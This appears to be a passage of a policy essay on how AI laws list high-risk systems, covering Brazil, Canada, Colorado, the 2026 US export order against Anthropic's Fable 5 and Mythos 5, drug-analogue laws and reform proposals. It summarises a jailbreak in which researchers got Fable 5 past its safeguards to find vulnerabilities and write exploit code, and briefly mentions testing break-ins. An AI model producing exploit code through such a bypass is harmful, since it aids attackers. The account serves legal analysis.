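Brazil's Senate passed bill 2338/2023 in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies was still discussing it on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). Congress had put off the vote until after that month's elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). If the Chamber makes significant changes, the Senate will have to vote again.

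The Brazilian Senate's text lists high-risk uses much as the EU does. A new national system of regulators could add others based on the probability and severity of harm and at least one other criterion, such as how hard the harm would be to reverse. Providers of unlisted systems would still have to tell people they are dealing with AI and respect their rights to privacy and non-discrimination. Only the executive can propose new administrative bodies, so in December 2025 the government had to submit a separate bill to create the regulatory system (Barbieri Advogados' *Brazil’s AI Act*). Until Congress passes both bills, nobody will have the power to extend the list.

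Canada's government took the opposite approach in 2022 by proposing an act with no list. A system would have been "high-impact" if it met criteria that the cabinet would set later by regulation, so Parliament would have approved the duties without knowing which systems they applied to. In 2023 the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, promised amendments to cover health care, policing, and decisions about justice and employment, among other uses (The Logic's *Champagne pledges to spell out types of AI applications*). A witness before the parliamentary committee recalled that these uses would go in a schedule that the government could update by regulation (openparliament.ca). The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

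Canada's bill contained one useful idea for unlisted systems. It would have made it a crime to release any AI system, listed or not, while knowing that it was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm, or being reckless about that likelihood, if the harm then occurred. But prosecutors could have used this offence only after someone had been hurt, and they would have had to prove what the company knew.

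### A tenant-screening tool under the five texts

Suppose a company sells landlords a tool that scores rental applicants on their income and payment history. The EU AI Act doesn't clearly list this use. The table shows its likely treatment elsewhere. It uses the 2026 version of Colorado's law, the Senate's version of Brazil's bill and the 2023 amendments to Canada's bill.

| Text | Covered by the main duties? | What decides it | If it isn't covered |
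|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Probably | Whether a refusal significantly affects a person's rights | Prior review by the company |
| Colorado | Yes, if the score materially influences the landlord | Housing is a named area | No duties for automated decisions |
| Vietnam | Only if the official list includes it | The Prime Minister's list | Very few duties |
| Brazil | Probably not | Whether renting a home counts as an essential service | Information, privacy and non-discrimination |
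| Canada | Possibly | Whether renting a home counts as a service | General criminal offence |

The Korean result rests on an analogy with employment, which the law names as an example even though nobody has a right to a particular job. That weakens the argument a company could make that refusing someone a flat takes no right away because nobody has a right to a particular flat. In Colorado, Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) includes housing among the areas of consequential decisions, so the only dispute would be about how much the score mattered.

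Colorado's approach works well here because a landlord makes an identifiable decision about an identifiable person. It would not help with a companion chatbot, which makes no such decision. South Korea's entry on individual judgments has the same limit, so a companion chatbot would normally need only the notices and labels required of generative AI, unless the government added a new area by decree.

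## The US export order against two unlisted AI models

The United States has no general federal law that sorts AI systems by risk. When officials became worried about two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law, which mainly regulates goods, software and technical information that cross a border. The models weren't on the department's list of controlled items, but a catch-all provision let the department act within hours.

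### EAR99 and its exceptions

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them and keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number. According to BIS, an item subject to the regulations but not on the list belongs to a class called EAR99. The International Trade Administration describes EAR99 items as mostly low-technology consumer goods, which companies can usually export without a licence.

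EAR99 is therefore a lenient default class, but a company may still need a licence if the item is going to an embargoed country, a user of concern or a prohibited use. Part 744 of the regulations contains the restrictions on users and uses. One of these, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, concerns military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries, and applies to any item under the regulations, listed or not. For example, a company would normally need no licence to sell office chairs to a school in Beijing, but it would need one if it knew that the chairs were for the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, and the bureau would review the application with a presumption of refusal.

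A company that doesn't know where its product will end up normally has no duty under this provision. BIS can change that by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that particular exports need a licence because the risk of diversion is unacceptable. The duty begins at once, without public notice or a chance to comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment to China, and that public restrictions often follow. The European Commission has a similar power to designate a single AI model but, unlike BIS, does not use it.

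In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the entry as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, no list entry restricted AI models in practice in June 2026. The entry had covered only the weights, so enforcing it would not have stopped foreigners from using a model that ran on an American company's servers.

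### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. It offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump orders a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models |
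| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce Department sends the letter, and Anthropic shuts both models down |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce Department allows trusted partners to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce Department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The letter of 12 June required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model inside or outside the United States. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. It also cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

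Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, points out that people register for AI services with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location. So Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, including the Americans whom the order didn't cover.

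On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate. Lutnick didn't mention Fable 5, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

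Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. His letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Two accounts of the security flaw

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

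Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, summarises the government's account as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that they imposed export controls only because the company refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and the vulnerabilities it found were minor and already known. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same examples, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code.

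Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models it tested, whereas the government published no evidence. The comparison is good evidence that the Amazon demonstration revealed no unusual ability, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless, because a method that works on easy examples might also work on hard ones. Anthropic says the technique gave no access to the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous.

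Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### Whether remote access is an export

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States, US export rules treat the release as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export. The Commerce Department applied this idea to people who typed questions into a model and read its answers.

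Harvard Law Review considers that a considerable stretch. A user of Fable 5 never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release. Mayer Brown adds that BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and that companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export control to remote access, which suggests that members thought existing law didn't cover it.

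The department could reply that foreign AI companies can use distillation to copy a model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude finished programs. The comparison with software isn't perfect, since distillation may be a more practical way to copy a product. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, so the risk would more easily justify limits on bulk use than a ban on a Canadian lawyer who asks five questions.

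### An order broader than its legal basis

Lutnick cited the military-intelligence provision of Part 744. That provision concerns named countries, but his order covered citizens of every foreign country, including American allies. The provision normally applies to a use or user connected with military intelligence, and Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick didn't explain in his letter which such uses the models made possible.

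The provision does cover "diversion", which gives the department a partial answer. A Russian intelligence officer could open an account through a company in France, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use. The diversion argument also does little to justify excluding Anthropic's foreign engineers, because the company knew who they were. Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to repair the flaw.

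Lutnick also relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This power fits a new AI model better, and it isn't limited to military intelligence. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), two Republican and two Democratic House members asked whether the department had followed the Act's process of consulting other agencies and notifying the public before it identified the models as an emerging technology, and if not, why it thought it could skip these steps.

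### The government's best case

Rozenshtein, writing three days after the order and before its text was public, considered the legal framework at least plausible. The weights, which are technology in the ordinary sense, would be the easiest item to control. A control on them could cover foreign employees who handle them, but not the public, who never receive them.

A more ambitious argument is that the model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user working instructions for such a tool, Anthropic has clearly released those instructions. The department could then defend a complete ban as a precaution by arguing that the safeguards didn't reliably stop dangerous answers.

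This is the government's strongest argument because it doesn't require treating every conversation as an export. But it makes the order's legality depend on how well the safeguards worked, which the two sides disputed. Harvard Law Review also objects that Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers, and didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help develop.

According to a 2021 Bureau of Industry and Security rule, the Act also requires the President to control what Americans do in connection with foreign military intelligence services. If the government relied on that power, it might not need to prove an export, but it would still need a link to those services, which most foreign users of Fable 5 plainly lacked.

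No court has ruled on any of these arguments. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export control law, MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Anthropic negotiated with the government and didn't challenge the order in court. The Commerce Department can therefore rely on the same theory again.

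### How well the catch-all worked

The "is informed" letter is the fastest catch-all among the laws compared here. The department stopped two models three days after their release and lifted the restriction 18 days later, whereas the EU takes five years on average to restrict a PFAS. By the earlier calculation, imposing and lifting restrictions quickly reduces the harm from either kind of mistake. But an 18-day restriction still does a lot of harm when a company has, as Anthropic said, deployed a model to hundreds of millions of people.

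The order was both too broad and too narrow. It cut off American hospitals and banks along with foreign spies, because Anthropic couldn't separate them. Anyone could still use Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that could find the same vulnerabilities, and no American licence requirement can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The R Street Institute also notes that if Anthropic had managed to keep Fable 5 open to Americans, an American could legally have asked it a question and forwarded the answer abroad.

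The department published no standard for deciding when a flaw is serious enough to justify an order. The FDA also puts some products in a strict class without proving them dangerous, but it tells firms in advance what evidence will get a product reclassified. Anthropic had to learn through daily negotiations what it would take to be released from the order. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could take a more orderly approach under existing law by describing the worrying capabilities in 0Y521, a holding category of the control list, so that every developer would know which capabilities were covered.

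Anthropic could have applied for a licence, though the military-intelligence provision carries a presumption of denial. Spencer Fane found that the withdrawal letter does not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal if the department reimposes its controls. A court could have reviewed the order, but the dispute ended before one did. Some delay in review is inevitable in an emergency. If such orders expired after a few weeks unless the government justified them, it could still act quickly, though this order lasted less than three weeks even without such a rule.

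It is harder to judge whether the department treated companies equally. It sent no such letter to OpenAI, although GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Critics suspected a political motive, because the administration had been in conflict with Anthropic since the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A non-political explanation is that Fable 5's safeguards restricted a more capable model than GPT-5.5, so officials had reason to worry more about a flaw in them. Without published standards, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, including competitors trying to predict whether their own models will be next.

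### The voluntary review of new models

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to promise a gentler approach. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text. It told agencies to create a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities, and put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can:

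- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

This test measures directly what a model can do, while training compute is only a rough measure of it. But because the tests are classified, a developer has to ask where its model stands, whereas it can check a compute threshold itself.

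The executive order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including export control. A developer may refuse the voluntary review, but the Commerce Department can still impose export controls on its models by letter.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this combination amounts to licensing. Its main example is GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release in July. The Center is a frequent critic of Trump, but on the day of the limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly called the arrangement a de facto preapproval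 regime.

OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the government on a repeatable process. A company that has just seen a rival lose its best product in an evening will find it hard to refuse a request from the same government, though OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be cautious, and two cases in one month are a small sample. Such a request differs from a formal licence mainly in that the company has no published criteria to meet and no refusal to appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate and objects mostly to the secrecy and the lack of limits.

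On 3 August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to explain its criteria, its legal authority and how a company could rebut a finding or appeal. They warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and said that a lasting process needed a law from Congress. The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework that month but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still secret on 13 October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

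## Proposals for changing how AI laws list systems

Before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by letter, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, had called for a more formal approach, an "FDA for AI" that would license frontier models. The administration later walked back his comments. Other reformers would register AI systems without approving them, define them by their effects, or regulate the largest developers as companies.

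### A strict class with a quick exit

An FDA-style regulator could put each new kind of advanced model in a strict class and let its developer move it to a lighter one by supplying evidence, as De Novo does for medical devices. The June order gave Anthropic no such published route. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026), a newsletter article, opposes licensing but argues that unexplained orders are worse, because companies will delay new models if they can't tell what might trigger a ban. It calls on Congress to pass a law with clear standards and put civilian officials in charge.

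A licensing regulator would first have to decide what evidence is enough to approve a model. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that drug companies know which risks to test for and how to run a clinical trial. Methods of testing AI models for danger are largely improvised and keep changing as the models do. Without reliable tests, a regulator might refuse harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

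Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments license private firms to work out the tests. A government would set the result it wants, for example that a model must not make building a biological weapon easier than existing tools do. Competing firms would turn this into specific requirements, and each developer would choose one of the firms as its regulator. This could bring in expertise that governments struggle to hire, but developers would be tempted to choose the most lenient firm, so officials would have to check the firms' work. There would also have to be enough firms to avoid delays like those in the EU's review of laboratory tests.

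Hassett's licence would have covered frontier models, which few small companies build. If a strict class covered every new kind of AI product and worked like De Novo, a small developer would pay about $48,000 and wait about nine months. A start-up with less than a year's funding left could fail while it waited.

### Registration without approval

Registration would inform officials without making developers wait for a decision. In July 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of frontier models, starting just above the size of GPT-4. Before offering such a model in the country, a developer would have to disclose how much computation and data it had used, how it had tested the model, and what it knew about the model's abilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test. The government would keep the information confidential and could penalise false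 or incomplete answers.

Commercial buyers would have to check the register, much as employers check that a new worker has the right to work. Officials could then stop most use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration, which Hadfield calls an "off-switch".

For AI agents, the register would mainly help people enforce their rights. If an agent orders goods and never pays, the supplier needs to know whom to sue. Hadfield would link each agent to a person or company that is responsible for it, much as companies already give the state an address for receiving legal papers. She thinks the law may have to let agents own property and answer lawsuits themselves if they become independent enough.

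REACH registration is mixed evidence for this idea. Officials learn from it who makes each chemical, but many of the files are poor. An AI register would have the same weakness unless someone checked the entries.

The form should be only a small burden for a small developer, though the developer would also have to check the registration of any model it bought. The power to suspend registrations is harder to defend, because an official who can suspend one whenever a risk seems serious enough has much the same power that the Commerce Department used in June. Without published grounds for suspension and a quick appeal, registration could turn into licensing.

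### Reclassification after sale

A law can also leave a new system in a light class and move it up later, for example after a serious incident, when it reaches a certain number of users, or when someone discovers a new ability. The EU's power to designate general-purpose models, which it has not used, already takes account of their abilities and business users. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks don't give regulators the tools to oversee AI agents and step in when necessary. Their argument supports continuing to review an agent's class after sale.

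In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that if new abilities trigger new duties, developers have a reason not to look for those abilities. They add that experts still disagree about how to measure dangerous abilities. They would cautiously consider such a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities. Relying on companies to report their own incidents creates a similar problem. A company's number of customers is harder to hide because it shows up in the company's accounts.

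The best precedent is the EPA's significant new use rules, which respond to changes in how people use a chemical. The Commission had trouble with short, unreliable incident reports, which is evidence against an automatic trigger. Such a trigger would have moved some systems by mistake and missed others.

This approach places almost no burden on a small developer at first. But if its product suddenly became popular or caused one serious incident, the developer could face all the high-risk duties at once and would need time to comply.

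### Drug laws that cover unlisted substances

A law can cover anything that has a certain effect or resembles something already listed, instead of naming each member of a class. Drug laws have used this approach for decades because makers can alter a molecule slightly to escape a list while keeping its effect. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), reports that 50 new psychoactive substances appeared in Europe in 2025, about one a week, and that it now monitors 1,050. *Genotoxic Potential of Metodesnitazene and Etodesnitazene* cites a United Nations count of 1,446 such substances in 153 countries since 2008.

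American drug law sorts controlled substances into five schedules, of which Schedule I is the strictest. Since 1986, the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act has let courts treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug. As GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) explains, prosecutors must prove three things:

- The substance has a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II.
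- Its actual, claimed or intended effect is substantially similar to that drug's effect, or stronger.
- Someone intends it for human consumption.

Prosecutors have to prove all this again in every case, even if another jury has already convicted someone for selling the same substance. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025) says that juries have reached inconsistent results. The US Department of Justice calls these prosecutions "cumbersome and resource intensive". *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues*, also from the Service, notes that some drugs escape the test because they combine the effects of several classes.

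### Britain's blanket ban

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply of any substance that can affect the mind of a person who consumes it, with exemptions including alcohol, caffeine and medicines. Prosecutors don't have to show that a substance resembles a listed drug.

The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that 332 retailers had closed or stopped selling the banned substances. Prosecutors had brought about 270 cases, which led to about 170 sentences. Adults' use of the substances fell considerably, mainly because fewer people aged 16 to 24 took them. The Home Office thought the Act was probably the main reason, since drug use as a whole hadn't fallen. But the ban covered the whole country, so researchers had no comparison group.

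The ban was much less effective outside the shops. Street dealers became the main source, and use in prisons continued or rose. Some vulnerable users appear to have moved to traditional drugs, though nobody had measured how many. Deaths linked to the substances fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland.

New substances also kept appearing. The Home Office suggested that this was because Britain punishes the supply of listed drugs more heavily and because makers want to escape other countries' lists.

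### Fentanyl as a class

The United States chose group listing for the painkiller fentanyl. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) temporarily put a family of related molecules in Schedule I, including some that nobody had yet made. Congress extended the order ten times before making it permanent in July 2025. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) defines the family by five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule, such as replacing one of its rings. The attorney general may publish a list of members, but the ban also covers molecules that fit the definition and aren't on that list.

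China adopted a similar ban in May 2019. GAO compared figures from before and after the two bans.

| Measure in the United States | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Police and laboratory reports of unlisted fentanyl analogues | 7,058 (2016–2017) | 787 (2018–2019) |
| Seizures of fentanyl and analogues from China | 352 (fiscal 2018) | 10 (fiscal 2020, to July) |
| Seizures of fentanyl and analogues from Mexico | 220 (fiscal 2018) | 669 (fiscal 2020, to July) |

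The fall in reports is smaller than it looks because GAO's later figure leaves out eleven analogues that the DEA had listed by name shortly before its order. Those analogues accounted for another 5,065 reports in 2018 and 2019. With them included, the total fell by only about 17%, to 5,852. The seizures suggest that much of the supply moved from China to Mexico, although GAO notes that other factors, such as better detection, may have contributed.

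Prosecutors had used the class-wide order in only eight cases by December 2020. Under the order, they did not have to prove that a substance acts like fentanyl, so civil rights groups objected that a court could convict someone over a harmless substance.

Makers also turned to opioids outside the family. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)* (2026) associates the American and Chinese bans with the rise of opioids such as nitazenes, which have a different structure. Reuters reports that nitazenes played a part in 195 deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times as many as the year before. Euronews (2026) describes a newer group, the orphines, which has nine identified members and has been linked to more than 30 deaths. The timing is consistent with the bans pushing makers toward these drugs, but it doesn't prove that they did.

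According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), critics say the act's definition includes inactive molecules and misses dangerous opioids with other structures. A 2019 bill would instead have listed every substance that activates the mu opioid receptor, the main target of fentanyl and nitazenes. That would have made it harder to avoid the law by switching to a different opioid, but it would also have covered morphine, so the law would have needed exceptions for medicines.

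The 2025 law provides no quick way to remove molecules from Schedule I if they turn out to be harmless or useful. Researchers can study them with a DEA registration, and the agency had approved all 28 who applied by early 2021. But one researcher told GAO that he had no Schedule I registration because his small institution lacked the staff to manage the process. The 2025 law simplified registration, mainly for research with federal funding or FDA clearance.

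### Effect and resemblance in AI law

Ball and Ramakrishnan use a Texas bill, HB 1709, to show how far a definition based on effect can reach. The bill, which legislators considered until March 2025, covered AI decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs or to services such as banking and health care. Companies would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the bill might have covered even posting a job advertisement on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees it. The bill would probably have exempted the small employer in their example, but the objection still applies to larger ones.

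Most AI companies are more like the British shops than the street dealers. They have offices, contracts and reputations, so many would obey a broad rule without being prosecuted. But AI uses are harder to compare than drugs because they have no molecular structure. A chemist can check whether a molecule fits the fentanyl definition, but two lawyers may disagree about whether tenant screening is close enough to credit scoring.

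The switch from BPA to BPS is a good reason to cover close relatives of listed uses. Colorado's repeal of its 2024 Act shows the political risk of attaching heavy duties to a broad test. A small developer would probably have to pay a lawyer to learn whether the law covered its product. That cost would be easier to justify if close relatives of listed uses carried only light duties at first, such as telling people that software had assessed them.

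### Power to add whole areas

Some respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted new areas in Annex III, which the Commission can't add itself. Legislators could give the Commission the wider power that South Korea's government has. This might be useful for companion chatbots, which fit none of the eight existing areas. The order against Anthropic's models shows the risk of giving officials broad powers without clear limits.

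A temporary power would reduce that danger. In an emergency, the DEA can put a substance in Schedule I for up to two years, with a possible one-year extension, after considering three factors instead of the usual eight. The Commission could similarly list housing for two years while Parliament and the member states' governments decided whether to keep it. However, an expiry date doesn't guarantee a real decision, as the ten extensions of the fentanyl order show.

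The main drawback for small developers would be uncertainty. They could launch a product lawfully and then face the full high-risk duties a few months later, without any vote by legislators.

### Duties on the developing company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies, the way financial law regulates many banks and insurers. In their sample text, the rules cover a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for general AI. They estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. A covered company might have to report regularly on its precautions and on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it trains, stores or uses. Officials would not have to decide whether an update counts as a new model.

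These duties could also cover dangers that don't come from a single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or dozens of small models working together. The break-ins during testing in 2026 support this approach, because a company-wide duty would apply whether or not the model involved had gone on the market.

Three American states have laws on safety frameworks for frontier AI, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for a federal law, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by the advocacy group ARI (2026). ARI objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and reports that the three leading developers have each weakened or worked around their own commitments in the past two years. This is a serious objection to laws that only require companies to publish and follow their own plans,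 but a law could also set minimum standards for the same companies.

A developer might also split itself into several companies to stay below the spending limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat linked companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. They have no good answer for dangerous systems from smaller developers, such as DeepNude, whose maker did a great deal of harm while spending far less than $1 billion.

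This proposal costs small developers nothing directly. It also tells officials nothing about what those developers sell.

### Narrow lists backed by liability

Some critics of regulation would keep the lists short and leave everything else to lawsuits and existing laws on fraud, discrimination, medicine or banking. *Law Proofing the Future*, the law review article that favours the common law, takes roughly this position. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly agree. They note that many harmful uses of AI, such as identity fraud, are already illegal, and they doubt that legislators can foresee how people will use a general technology.

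The large number of harmless AI systems and the reach of the Texas bill both support this view. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud already has a regulator that understands banking, so a second set of duties might add little.

Tenant screening is a harder case, because an applicant who never learns that software rejected her has no reason to sue. Hadfield's point about agents adds another difficulty, because a victim can't sue until she knows who is behind the agent. Liability may therefore work only if there is at least a register and a duty to tell people about AI decisions.

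A small developer would save the cost of filing and waiting for approval. But a single large claim could bankrupt it, and the victim might then receive nothing.

### One unlisted agent under seven proposals

Suppose a company with twelve employees finishes an AI agent for landlords on 1 March 2028. The agent answers enquiries, books viewings and rejects applicants who seem unlikely to pay. It runs on a model from a developer that spends billions of dollars a year. On 10 October a newspaper reports that the agent has mistaken applicants for other people who have debts. One applicant sues on 15 November, and the company signs up its 10,000th landlord on 1 February 2029.

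These events are invented. The table assumes that Annex III still doesn't list tenant screening, and that each proposal became EU law on 1 January 2028 without the others.

| Proposal | Date it applies | First duty |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on large developers | 1 January 2028, for the model's developer only | Report on abilities, dangers and precautions |
| Strict class with an exit | 1 March 2028 | Submit evidence and wait, until about 4 December at De Novo's recent pace |
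| Registration of agents | 1 March 2028 | Name the company that answers for the agent |
| Effect or resemblance | 1 March 2028 | Assess the agent's effect on applicants |
| Reclassification | 10 October 2028 | Report the fault and start meeting the high-risk duties |
| Narrow list with liability | 15 November 2028 | Answer the lawsuit |
| Power to add areas | About 10 July 2029 | Meet the high-risk duties for the new area of housing |

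The last date assumes that the Commission starts work when the newspaper story appears, takes six months to draft the change, and waits three months for objections. The agent went on sale after 2 December 2027, so it is not exempt as an older system. If the newspaper had missed the story, reclassification would not have begun until 1 February 2029, under a rule for systems with at least 10,000 business users.

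In the strict class, a reviewer might find the fault before any applicant suffers, but landlords would wait nine months even if the agent had no fault. Registration would let the company start selling at once. It would not reveal the fault, but the rejected applicant could use it to find out whom to sue. A test of effect or resemblance would work from the first day only if the company admitted that the test covered its agent. The model's developer could meet all its duties and still not prevent the harm, because the agent mistook one person for another when it looked up their debts, and the small company built that part.
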